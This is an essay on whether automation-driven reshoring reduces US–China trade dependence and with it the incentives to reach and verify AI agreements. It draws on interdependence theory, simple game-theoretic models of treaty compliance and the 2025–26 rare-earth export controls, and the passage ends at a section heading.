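# Does automation-driven decoupling weaken the incentives for US–China cooperation on AI?

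## The question and its terms

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence and also large trading partners. Many politicians and international relations scholars have seen this trade as a reason for the two governments to avoid conflict and reach agreements. Robots may reduce some of that trade, and washing machines are one example. In 2019 GE Appliances, an American manufacturer, launched a line of front-loading washers built in China, because that was the quickest way to get them to American buyers. In June 2025 it announced a $490 million plan to move more than 15 models to a heavily automated building at its headquarters in Louisville, Kentucky. GE Appliances (2026) expects production there to begin in 2027.

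While American shops buy washers from China, a quarrel between the two governments could deprive a Chinese factory of its customer and the shops of their supplier. If robots in Kentucky made the washers instead, a quarrel would no longer carry that risk. For one product, this would change almost nothing between Washington and Beijing. But if the same thing happened across thousands of products, each government would have less to lose from a quarrel, at a time when both may need agreements on AI.

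Even the washer is not a clear-cut case, though. GE Appliances has belonged to Haier, a Chinese group, since 2016, so a Chinese owner stands to profit from the Kentucky plant. Robots also don't fully explain the move. Wallace reports in *Why GE Appliances will make more washing machines in Kentucky* that Kevin Nolan, the chief executive, told CNN that tariffs had sped up the decision but had not driven it. The project also involves public money, with up to $113.5 million in state tax incentives spread over it and an earlier project, according to the Kentucky governor's office's release *Gov. Beshear* (2025).

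### Dependence, decoupling and compute

Much of the vocabulary comes from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. In *Power and Interdependence* (2012), they use "interdependence" only where dealings between countries have costly effects on both. Two countries are therefore economically interdependent if each would bear real costs from losing its trade, investment or supply links with the other. The volume of trade is a poor measure of interdependence, because a country that imports all its oil depends on its suppliers far more than a country that spends the same sum on imported furs and perfume.

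The definition doesn't require the relation to be friendly or even profitable. Keohane and Nye count the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union as interdependence, and they write that conflict "may even increase" where interdependence is extensive. The claim that interdependence brings peace therefore needs its own evidence.

They also separate two kinds of cost. Sensitivity is the short-run cost of a disruption, before policy changes. Vulnerability is the cost that remains after a country has had time to find substitutes. Suppose two countries each import 35% of their petroleum and the price jumps. Both are equally sensitive, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is much more vulnerable.

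The grain trade of 1972 to 1975 is a real example of the same thing. Soviet purchases pushed American grain prices up sharply, so the United States was sensitive to the trade. But it could instead have stored the grain, accepted lower prices at home or sent more food aid abroad, whereas the Soviet Union's main alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. In Keohane and Nye's reading, this gave the United States the bargaining power, since the side that can more easily end the trade can threaten to do so.

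Robots mainly affect vulnerability, because a factory that can run cheaply at home is a substitute for imports. Trade statistics can therefore be a misleading measure of dependence. Vulnerability can fall while imports stay high, if the home factory is ready but idle or could be built quickly. A drop in imports may also leave vulnerability unchanged, if the home factory needs parts that only the other country makes.

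A few more terms follow from these:

- Decoupling is a lasting fall in the trade, investment and technology links between two economies, whatever its cause.
- Automation-driven decoupling is the part that happens because machines make home production cheap enough to replace imports. Tariffs and security policy cause decoupling too, and separating the causes is hard, as the washer already suggests.
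- Reshoring means moving production back to the country where the firm or its customers are. It need not involve China at all: GE Appliances also plans to spend more than $400 million on bringing dryer production to Louisville from Mexico.
- Rerouting means sending goods or parts through third countries, so that direct trade falls while the underlying dependence remains. A washer assembled in Mexico around a Chinese motor would be an example.
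- Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models.

Compute, unlike washing machines, is both something the two countries trade or refuse to trade and something an ambitious AI agreement would have to limit.

### The argument in five claims

The worry about automation and cooperation runs as follows.

1. Automation makes production at home cheaper than importing.
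2. Production therefore returns.
3. The two countries then depend less on each other.
4. With less to lose, each government has less incentive to cooperate.
5. AI agreements become harder to reach and to verify.

Each claim can be false even if all the earlier ones are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance of being true.

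The economist Susan Helper told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that automation, by cutting direct labour costs, can tip the balance towards domestic production for a wider range of goods. She also pointed out in her *Written Testimony* (Helper 2026) that China runs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. China's robots don't quite cancel the effect, because automating both countries' factories shrinks the gap in labour costs but not the cost of freight. In a hypothetical example, a washer needs five hours of work, at $30 an hour in Kentucky and $8 in China, freight across the Pacific costs $40, and all other costs are equal. Labour makes the Kentucky washer $110 more expensive, more than the cost of freight, so the firm imports. If both factories automate until a washer takes one hour, the labour gap falls to $22, and making the washer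 in Kentucky becomes cheaper than importing it, even though the Chinese factory has just as many robots.

The claim assumes that everything else costs the same, which may not hold. In TRAILS's *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made*, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno suggest that China may be the country best placed to sustain production as factories automate. Its firms have patient capital and research laboratories close to the factory floor, and they face fierce competition at home. If those advantages make Chinese robots, parts and engineering cheaper, China stays ahead even when making the washer takes no labour.

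Factories may also not return even if automation lowers their costs on paper. American firms have been slow to adopt robots. Helper finds that small manufacturers often lack the technical staff to choose and install them, and hesitate to invest when their customers will not commit to buying enough. Even automated plants need workers, and about 22% of US plants cite a lack of labour or skills as a key reason for running below capacity, according to an analysis of Census Bureau data that Jason Miller of Michigan State University described to Wallace.

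Production may also return without reducing dependence by much, because the robots may be imported. American factories still relied on foreign-made robots in May 2025, as the title of Axios's *America's manufacturing future still needs foreign robots* (2025) indicates, and Chinese robot makers were growing rapidly. A country that stops importing washers and starts importing the machines that make them still depends on imports, but its sensitivity is probably lower, since a factory keeps running for a while if deliveries of new robots stop. Its vulnerability is less clear, because robots wear out and need spare parts. The section "How far the two economies have separated, and how much is due to automation" tests these three economic claims and examines how far direct trade has already fallen.

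The step from less dependence to less cooperation is political and does not depend on automation. Decoupling by tariff would have the same effect on what each side stands to lose. If automation does drive decoupling, though, the result should be harder to bargain away, because a government can offer to lift a tariff in exchange for something but can't offer to undo a company's decision to build a factory. Nolan said of the Kentucky plant that the tariffs "could go away tomorrow" and his company still would not reverse its decision.

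The step fails if trade never gave governments much reason for restraint. A commentary for the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (July 2026) points to the "China shock", the concentrated job losses that Chinese imports caused in parts of the United States. Trade produced large gains overall, but the anger of those who lost out fed nationalism and protectionism. "Evidence on whether trade prevents conflict" covers the link between trade and peace in general, and "What the US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026 show" covers whether there is a similar link in AI diplomacy.

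The remaining claim is about reaching and verifying agreements. Whether governments reach one depends on what they want, which the section on the talks examines. Verification depends on what they can observe. The decoupling that matters for this is in chips, since moving appliance factories back to the United States would not change what an inspector could learn about a Chinese data centre. "How separate chip industries affect verification" covers this part of the claim.

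### Avoiding war and keeping an AI agreement

A government can have a strong incentive to avoid war but little incentive to sign and keep an AI agreement, or the reverse. Discussions of trade and cooperation often merge these two incentives.

Trade bears on war quite directly. War would interrupt trade, everyone would notice the war, and the loss would follow whether or not anybody had planned it as a punishment. An AI agreement is different because a government might break it in secret. A rough inequality helps here. A government has reason to keep an agreement when

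$$D + p\,(S + T) > G$$

where $G$ is what it would gain by cheating and $D$ is the harm that cheating would do to itself, for instance by losing control of a dangerous system that it had trained in secret. $S$ is the value of the other side's restraint, $T$ is the trade or other reward tied to the agreement, and $p$ is the chance that the other side detects the cheating and responds by withdrawing both. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these. Still, the inequality shows where decoupling enters. Less trade means a smaller $T$, and separate chip industries might mean a smaller $p$. It also shows that $T$ is worth little when $p$ is close to zero: a trade penalty deters nobody who expects to get away with it.

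$T$ also arises only if somebody ties trade to the agreement. This is called issue linkage, which means making a concession in one field, such as AI, depend on a reward or penalty in another, such as trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one way to do this. An international organisation would certify states that meet common standards, and certified states would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Other proposals offer a share in the benefits of AI. The review treats these incentives as additional to the main motive, which is to reduce risk.

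That main motive can operate with very little trade. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, published during Donald Trump's first term, already described the danger that military AI could set off a rapid and unintended escalation as an incentive for both sides to agree on limits. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) relies on historical evidence that rivals can talk and cooperate while competing. These arguments concern $D$ and $S$, which may be large enough to support an agreement even if $T$ is zero.

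### What an AI agreement could ask for

A government needs more incentive to cooperate when it has to give up more, and "an AI agreement" can mean anything from a telephone line between governments to foreign inspectors reading the code of a country's developers.

The least demanding kind of cooperation is a channel for reporting incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set one up and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel doesn't limit anyone's research. Each side has very little to gain by cheating and very little to verify beyond whether the other answers and tells the truth, so weak incentives may well be enough.

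Sharing safety practices requires more of the two countries, which would exchange methods for testing or securing AI systems or adopt common standards for them. Some of this already happens without a treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, and has remained the largest since, despite limited cooperation between the governments. Each side worries that a safety method it shares may also help the other build stronger systems, so how much it gives up by sharing depends a good deal on the method.

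Verified limits on compute or training are far more demanding. They are part of compute governance, the rules on who may obtain or use large amounts of compute and the means of enforcing them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows what such limits might involve. Each party would ban training runs above a set threshold. Inspectors would check that the code of permitted runs used only approved techniques, and a central technical body could order a run to pause if monitoring found worrying capabilities. The draft cites as precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the displacement of warships. It also notes that any AI agreement must somehow deal with Taiwan, home to TSMC, the leading maker of AI chips.

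Limits like these depend on verification, the means by which each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on covert violations, and its main example is a bilateral agreement between the United States and China. It leaves aside enforcement, which is a separate problem from detection. Trade dependence could help a country punish violations, but it helps detect them only in special cases, such as when one country's firms supply the other's chips and know roughly how many they have sold. Current policy is far from a verified agreement. In November 2026, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

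### Four views

People who disagree about automation and cooperation mostly disagree about which of these incentives matters most. Some hold that trade ties make AI agreements easier because they give each government something to lose and something to offer, so automation-driven decoupling would make agreements harder. Others answer that dependence invites coercion. Scholars call this weaponised interdependence, which means using a central position in a supply or information network to coerce those who rely on it. The risk is greatest at chokepoints, the stages of a supply chain that few firms or countries control and that are hard to replace. A third group thinks the shared danger from AI matters more than trade, and that governments that fear the same accident will cooperate whether or not they trade with each other. The most far-reaching view is that advanced AI could remove most of the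 gains from trade, meaning the extra a country gets by trading rather than producing everything itself. If so, past experience of partial decoupling may be a poor guide to what follows.

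## The case that trade ties make AI agreements easier

The belief that trade restrains governments is much older than AI. Norman Angell championed it in *The Great Illusion* (1909), which argued that war had become futile, though many people remember him as declaring a European war impossible. He reasoned that wealth in industrial countries rested on credit and on contracts that crossed borders. A conqueror who confiscated property would wreck the credit that gave it value, and one who left it with its owners would gain nothing. Angell wrote that no individual German obtained a single mark's worth of Alsatian property after Germany annexed Alsace.

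Angell put his hope in the public coming to understand this. He never denied that governments might fight for no gain, so the war of 1914 doesn't refute him. But it suggests that the prospect of heavy losses won't stop leaders who misjudge those losses or think the war is worth them.

### What a government stands to lose

Later writers turned from the futility of conquest to what countries would lose by breaking off trade. Keohane and Nye asked which side could more easily do without the relationship, and the political scientist Dale Copeland tried to estimate how large the loss would be. He gives an example in his reply to a debate on his book *Economic Interdependence and War* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). A country would have a GDP of 100 without trade and has 110 with it. If its partner cuts the trade, GDP falls to 85 rather than 100, because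 the country has specialised and given up industries it now needs. It therefore stands to lose 25, of which only 10 is the gain from trade. The partner, whose GDP would fall from 107 to 95, stands to lose only 12.

Copeland (2022) argues in *When Trade Leads to War* that leaders look to future trade more than to current trade. On this account, a dependent state whose leaders expect trade to continue has good reason to be moderate, because trade is making it stronger. If they expect to lose access to markets or raw materials, the same dependence gives them a reason to act before the state declines. Japan opened up to trade and grew dependent on it from 1880 to 1930, then saw Britain, France and the United States retreat into closed economic zones. It attacked in 1941, after Franklin Roosevelt's oil embargo and three rounds of diplomacy in which Tokyo tried to persuade Washington to relax its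 sanctions.

In this theory, expectations of future trade can matter even when there is hardly any current trade to lose. According to an Independent Institute review of Copeland's later book, after a trade deal in 1972 the Soviet Union pulled back for a time in Vietnam and let the United States manage the Arab–Israeli conflict of 1973. When a domestic scandal kept the United States from following through on the deal, the Soviet Union renewed its support in Vietnam, moved into several African countries and invaded Afghanistan. This sequence fits Copeland's account but doesn't establish it, because many other things changed in those years.

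Copeland's wider evidence has a similar weakness. He finds that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of 40 historical periods, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*. Benjamin Fordham, another political scientist, objects in the roundtable that Copeland looked only at crises, wars and the years leading up to them. That leaves out pairs of countries that traded and stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896, where one would look for evidence that trade helps keep the peace. Fordham also regards the theory as a correct statement of the ordinary argument that countries avoid conflict for fear of losing trade, since the trade they stand to lose is always future trade. Monteiro and Debs (2018) add in *An Economic Theory of War* that the theory doesn't trace expectations to objective features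 of the international system. Automation might provide such a feature, because a robot factory under construction is a visible reason to expect fewer imports.

### Cutting trade to show resolve

The prospect of losing trade may not make war less likely, as Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) show with a bargaining problem in *Investing in the Peace*. Suppose two states dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting would cost state A $20. A knows only that fighting would cost state B between $0 and $40. A's best offer to B is $30, which B accepts if its cost is above $20. Otherwise, B fights. Now suppose the two also trade, and that peace preserves a benefit of $10 for each. Peace is worth more to B than before, but A knows this and cuts its offer to $20. B fights in the same cases as before, so trade has changed how the money is divided but not the risk of war.

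Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, reaches a similar result. Trade makes a potential aggressor less willing to fight, but it also tempts the aggressor by making the target more willing to give way, so the net effect on conflict is indeterminate.

This objection probably applies more to negotiating an AI agreement than to keeping one. A government that badly needs trade may have to accept worse terms. Once both governments have signed, the terms are fixed, and the full value of the trade they could lose is a reason not to cheat. But Morrow's point still applies in another form, because the injured government may need the trade too. It may then leave a breach unpunished, and the cheater may expect that.

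Morrow, and Gartzke and colleagues, argue that economic ties can help governments settle disputes without fighting. Any government can say it is determined, but one that gives up profitable ties shows that it means it, because a bluffer would rather keep the money. The other side can then improve its offer before fighting starts. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, when France and Germany quarrelled over Morocco, France and Britain withdrew funds from German banks. The resulting financial crisis threatened Germany's currency, and Germany conceded that November. In 1956 the United States began selling pounds on 5 November to make Britain withdraw from the Suez Canal, and Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

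Such signals could help in disputes over an AI agreement, for example when one government suspects the other of a secret training run. If the two still trade, the first can suspend some imports to show how seriously it takes the matter. Without trade, it has few options between a diplomatic protest and sabotage or force. The historical cases concern money, however, and Gartzke and colleagues argue that capital markets react to political risk more reliably than trade does. If robots made washing machines that are now imported, governments could still send signals through capital markets largely as before.

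### Firms and workers who want calm

Governments do little of the trading themselves. Fordham points out that the gains go mainly to private firms and investors, so their interests have to reach policymakers somehow, for example through lobbying. In *Mutually Assured Disruption*, Christensen (2023) cites the political scientist Helen Milner's explanation for why there were so few trade conflicts in the 1970s and 1980s. Manufacturers had begun to build products from parts made in several countries. A tariff would have raised the price of their parts and invited retaliation against their finished goods, so they had reason to hesitate before asking for one.

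Workers whose jobs depend on exports have a similar interest, and a government that fears unemployment may listen to them even if they cannot vote it out.

Lobbying can also worsen relations, since, as Fordham notes, some groups gain from cutting trade and might promote hostility to bring that about. A firm that has just built an automated plant at home has more to gain from a tariff on foreign rivals than an importer does. GE Appliances has interests on both sides because it is Chinese-owned. Even firms that favour calm relations do so to protect their own sales. They have no special reason to favour limits on AI, and a chipmaker that hopes to sell to both countries has a reason to oppose such limits.

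### Production networks in East Asia

Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, extends Milner's reasoning from tariffs to war. In 1993 the scholar Aaron Friedberg judged East Asia more prone to conflict than Europe because it had territorial disputes, an unsettled history and little trade within the region. Yet East Asia has had no new war between states since 1979, when China invaded Vietnam. Christensen attributes much of this to cross-border production chains and China's place in them.

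Christensen grants that nobody can prove why a war didn't happen, so he looks for cases where dependence visibly changed a decision. Beijing has been hostile to Taiwan's government since 2016 and often uses trade to punish other countries, but its sanctions on Taiwan have fallen mostly on things like fruit and soft drinks. About 70% of what Taiwan sells to the mainland is electronics and telecommunications equipment, which the mainland's own exporters need. In his other case, China had strong reasons to sell Russia large numbers of weapons after the invasion of Ukraine, but by 2023 it apparently had not done so. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had threatened measures that could cripple whole Chinese industries, including makers of ordinary chips that still relied on American equipment.

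The Taiwan case shows that Beijing protects its own supply of chips, but not that trade has prevented an invasion. Christensen himself says military deterrence in the Taiwan Strait matters too. The Russian case is closer to what an AI agreement would need, because Washington tied a specific economic penalty to specific conduct and China seems to have held back.

Christensen, following the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that such a threat must come with an assurance that the other side will not be punished if it complies. He contrasts Raimondo's threat with the American restrictions on advanced chips from October 2022, which aimed to keep China weaker whatever it did. No near-term improvement in China's behaviour would have led Washington to lift them, and he calls them economic warfare rather than a sanction. If broad decoupling made Chinese leaders believe that they would lose American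 markets anyway, they would have less reason to comply with American demands. Christensen thinks China would then be more likely to arm Russia, use force against Taiwan, or press its claims in the East and South China Seas more aggressively.

Likewise, a government can offer chips or market access in exchange for verified limits on AI only if the other side believes that complying would bring the chips or access. Christensen also reports that investment between the two countries had fallen steeply by 2023, which leaves less of the capital that Gartzke and colleagues consider the better signal.

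### Habits and channels of negotiation

Trade also gives officials, regulators and executives reasons to deal with each other regularly. Keohane and Nye emphasized these many channels between societies, but Gartzke and colleagues object that such work never specifies how the channels change the incentive to compete. One plausible answer is that people who already meet about tariffs can easily raise another subject, and know whom to call when something goes wrong.

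*Managing Sino-American interdependence* (Xu, 2026), written after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, describes the two economies as locked in "mutually assured economic pain". Xu, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks this pain steadies relations only if the governments respect basic limits and keep talking. He cites the energy trade between Russia and Europe, which was lopsided and concentrated in one sector and did not prevent the war in Ukraine. For Xu, open channels are partly a condition for trade to steady relations, whereas in the argument from habit they are a result of trade.

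Recent events don't fit that argument well. In October 2025, Da (2025), an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, saw a paradox: the two economies were decoupling fast while the relationship looked increasingly resilient. That same month, Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea, which Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* presents as a sign of relative strategic calm. If relations become steadier while trade shrinks, the volume of trade is unlikely to be the cause. A defender of the liberal view could reply that the trade dispute itself led the two leaders to negotiate. In that case, automation would remove an occasion for talks, because the leaders would have no reason to meet about goods their countries no longer traded.

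### When robots do the decoupling

Parajuli's *A New Threat to Peace*, a 2014 essay in the student newspaper *The Dartmouth*, is an early version of the worry about automation. Using the iPhone as an example, it argued that in a war the United States would lose a market and much of its production capacity, and China would lose jobs that its government needs to keep the public calm. It predicted that robots and 3D printers would end this mutual dependence because they would make shipping pointless, firms had strong reasons to adopt them, and Chinese workers could not adapt. The last reason looks weak now, given how many robots Chinese factories use themselves.

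A stronger version of the argument would rest on the mechanisms above. Firms that have brought production home stop lobbying for calm relations, and governments have fewer imports to suspend as a signal. A country also loses less if trade is cut off. In Copeland's example, a country with robots might gain only 4 from trade and fall only to 98 without it, so it would lose 6 instead of 25.

But under Copeland's theory, losing that dependence isn't simply bad. The dependence that restrained Japan while trade was open also made the embargo intolerable, and a Japan able to produce its own oil would have had much less reason to attack. If robots make the United States and China self-sufficient at about the same pace, they remove both the restraint and the fear of being cut off. Uneven automation is more clearly dangerous. If American factories automate and stop buying Chinese goods while China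 still depends on export markets, the United States loses little from a quarrel. Chinese leaders, meanwhile, see their markets closing, and may not much care whether tariffs or automation are the cause.

### A worked example

A small repeated game with invented numbers makes the link between trade and an AI agreement more precise. Each year, two governments choose whether to keep an agreement. Breaking it brings a one-off gain of 100, perhaps from a secret lead in military AI. Keeping it is worth 10 a year, and trade is worth another 30. After a breach, the agreement and trade both end permanently.

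Governments care less about later benefits than about immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.8, a benefit next year counts for 0.8 of the same benefit now, a benefit the year after for 0.64, and so on. All future years together are then worth 4 times the yearly sum:

$$0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \dots = \frac{0.8}{1-0.8} = 4$$

When trade is worth 30 a year, a cheater therefore gives up 4 × (10 + 30) = 160 to gain 100, so a government that compares the two keeps the agreement. If trade is worth only 10 a year, the cheater gives up 80, so it is better off cheating. The gain and loss are equal when trade is worth 15 a year. In the inequality from the previous section, $G$ is 100, $S$ is 40, $D$ is zero, $p$ is one, and $T$ falls from 120 to 40.

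Copeland's point about expectations means that cheating can become worthwhile before trade falls. Suppose trade is still worth 30 this year, but both governments expect it to shrink by a fifth every year as factories automate. Future trade is then worth about 53 instead of 120, and a government that cheats gives up about 93 in total, which is little enough to make cheating worthwhile this year.

### Would a breach on AI really end trade?

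The agreement in the example survives only because a breach ends trade. On its own, the agreement is worth 40 to each side, far short of 100. Trade doesn't stop automatically when somebody trains a forbidden model, so a government would have to stop it and keep it stopped. The table shows how the example changes under weaker punishments, with trade worth 30 a year in every case.

| After a breach, the agreement ends and... | A cheater gives up | Does cheating pay? |
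|---|---|---|
| all trade ends for good | 160 | No |
| half of trade ends for good | 100 | Break-even |
| all trade stops for four years | 111 | No |
| all trade stops for three years | 99 | Just |
| all trade stops for one year | 64 | Yes |

Four years is a long time to boycott a major trading partner. By Da's account, the trade war of autumn 2025 began in early October and the truce came on 30 October, even though the dispute was over trade itself and involved strong feelings and powerful lobbies. The best evidence on the other side is the sanctions on Russia. Christensen observes that the advanced economies kept them up more firmly and for longer than many people had expected. But those sanctions were a response to an invasion that everybody could see, and a disputed report of a secret training run would be a much weaker basis for a boycott. Christensen also thinks Washington would find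 it harder to rally its allies against China, since many of them depend on China more than the United States does.

The condition is stricter when cheating might go undetected. Even if getting caught would end trade for good, a country gains by cheating unless the chance of detection is above 62.5%, because only then does the expected loss exceed the gain of 100. With trade worth 10 a year, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

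A threat to cut trade is harder to believe when carrying it out would also hurt the country making it. A government that stops trade gives up its own 30 a year without getting the agreement back, so it will be tempted to accept an apology and resume business. If robots have cut the value of trade to the United States to 10 a year while it remains 30 to China, an American threat becomes easier to believe, and carrying it out would hurt China just as much. China's threat becomes weaker because the United States has less to lose. The agreement would then bind China more firmly than it binds the United States, making it unattractive to Beijing.

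Governments could make punishment more dependable by writing it into the agreement. *Linkage Politics* models cooperation as a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if both keep cooperating, and allows a breach on one issue to trigger punishment on another. Linking helps when the trade agreement is strong enough to make up for the weakness of the AI agreement. Suppose a government would gain 100 once by breaking the AI agreement but lose only 40 in future benefits, while breaking its trade commitments would gain it 50 and lose it 120. Alone, the AI agreement fails. If the two are linked, breaking both gains 150 and loses 160, so both survive. But linking can also put trade at risk. If breaking the trade commitments would gain the government 70, breaking both would gain it 170, and both agreements would fail even though the trade agreement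 would have survived alone.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a narrower link, in which a coalition of democracies would make access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety standards and block uncertified AI services at the digital border. Under a standing rule, no one would have to start a trade war after each breach, and the coalition could lift the block when a supplier complies, as Christensen's argument about assurances requires. The rule also relies on trade in AI services, which factory robots would not replace. Its influence on Beijing would depend on how much Chinese developers want to sell in those markets and on whether the coalition could verify that suppliers meet the standards.

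## The case that dependence invites coercion

Defenders of trade ties argue that a country has reason to show restraint because it would lose from a break in trade, but its trading partner can also threaten it with that loss. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory on this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Any government can stop trade at its own border, so a country that gains from trade gives its partner's government the power to take those gains away.

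Hirschman was thinking of Nazi Germany, which in the 1930s drew in much of the trade of small countries in south-eastern Europe. Suppose two countries would each lose $1 billion a year if they stopped trading. That is 5% of income for a country with a $20 billion economy but only 0.1% for one with a $1 trillion economy, so the larger country can ask for a lot in return for continuing to trade. Hirschman called this the influence effect. He also described a supply effect, in which a government uses peacetime trade to build up stocks and shifts its purchases to reliable partners, leaving others with less leverage over it. In a column on interest.co.nz, the economic historian Barry Eichengreen sees this at work today in stockpiles of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in chips.

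Liu and Yang's *International Power* (2025) tested Hirschman's ideas with modern trade data. It found that when relations between countries worsen, governments adjust their trade to gain more power over each other in anticipation of disputes. China now has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). If Liu and Yang are right, trade does little to restrain rivalry, because rivals rearrange it as their relations worsen.

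In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argues that countries in constant contact get in each other's way and start to treat each other's domestic policy as their own business. An American factory subsidy, for example, becomes China's concern when it takes customers from a Chinese exporter. Waltz grants that contact helps people understand each other, but says it also gives them more to quarrel about. He writes that neither conflict nor war is possible without interdependence.

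Waltz offers little support for decoupling for the sake of peace, though, because his main claim is that interdependence does little to promote either peace or conflict. Factories in different parts of the Soviet Union relied on each other more closely than any two countries do, and the state fell apart anyway. He suspects that interdependence is more often a result of peace than a cause of it, since goods and capital flow freely where people already expect peace. On that view, automation-driven decoupling would change little.

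### Watching flows and cutting them

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Firms tend to join the service that other firms already use, so a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions, had roughly 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Banks built it to make messaging efficient, but it also gave governments a point at which to apply pressure.

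A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. Such a government can also shut others out of the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under pressure from the European Union and the United States.

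A country at the center of a network also needs the legal means to use that position. Much of the world's internet traffic ran through the United States, so American agencies could read it, but they had no legal power to make American internet companies cut off a foreign country. SWIFT is based near Brussels, but the European Union had no regulator comparable to the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions.

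Under this theory, only some trade is dangerous. Farrell and Newman point out that oil has so many sellers that no government controls a single point through which it must pass. Trade in washing machines is even safer, because many countries make them and buyers can wait.

Farrell and Newman expected coercion to weaken the networks that make it possible, because states that fear being cut off look for alternatives. In 2018 the United States barred ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from buying American parts. Afterward, the Chinese government seems to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers and how much it needed to build up its own.

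### The rare-earth controls and the Busan truce

Most of Farrell and Newman's examples in 2019 were American. The clearest Chinese example came in 2025, with rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Several of them go into the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). American firms spent only about $170 million on imported rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, while American imports of all Chinese goods exceeded $400 billion.

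On 2 April 2025 Trump announced steep new tariffs on most countries, with China among the hardest hit. Two days later China raised its tariffs and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep working at high temperatures. The rule applied to buyers everywhere, and officials decided each application individually. Both governments kept raising tariffs over the following week, until the American rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% and the Chinese rate on American goods reached 125%.

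The licences disrupted supply within weeks. In May, China shipped 46 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to the United States, 93% less than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures. Ford closed the Chicago plant that builds its Explorer for a week because it was short of magnets. The closure was a small loss for the American economy, but it showed that lacking a few tonnes of magnets could stop a car factory.

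In Geneva on 12 May, the two governments each cut tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days, but magnet shipments stayed low. Washington responded by using its own chokepoints, restricting sales to China of chip-design software and jet-engine parts. In London in June, China promised faster licences in return for the United States lifting its restrictions. That month Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. In a *Foreign Affairs* article excerpted in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell and Newman argue that the United States was easing its own threats to persuade rivals not to cripple parts of the US economy.

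The London arrangement held for about three months. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. On 9 October China announced far wider controls. They added five elements and some processing technology and, for the first time, covered products that foreign firms make with Chinese rare earths. Washington had long claimed similar authority over foreign-made semiconductors. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At Busan on 30 October, Xi agreed to suspend the October controls for a year, and Trump agreed to suspend the ownership rule for the same period and halve a 20% tariff he had imposed over fentanyl.

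Busan left the licences of April 2025 in place, and supply had recovered only partly by late 2026:

- In the first half of the year, magnet shipments to the United States ran about 20% below their 2022–2024 average, as Colliander (2026), in *Trots avtal*, reports from Bloomberg's analysis of Chinese customs data.
- In August they came to 512 tonnes, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). That is eleven times the figure for May 2025, but 13% less than in August 2025, before China had announced the October controls.
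- Exports of yttrium, which aircraft makers need for engine alloys and coatings, rose in July, as Smith (2026), in *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector*, notes.

A general shortage can't explain the gap, because China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, attributes the pattern to Beijing's discretion, with magnets flowing freely to most countries but not to the United States or, since January, to Japan. Some American buyers may have found other suppliers, which would lower Chinese exports to the United States without causing a shortage there. But the White House evidently still saw a problem, since it said after the Washington summit of September 2026 that it wanted shipments to return to "appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up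 a new AI safety* (2026).

At that summit the two leaders also extended the truce by two months, and in November China extended its pause on new rare earth controls until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate pause on restrictions covering gallium, germanium and antimony runs until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). A lapse could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets, according to Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026).

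### What the truce shows

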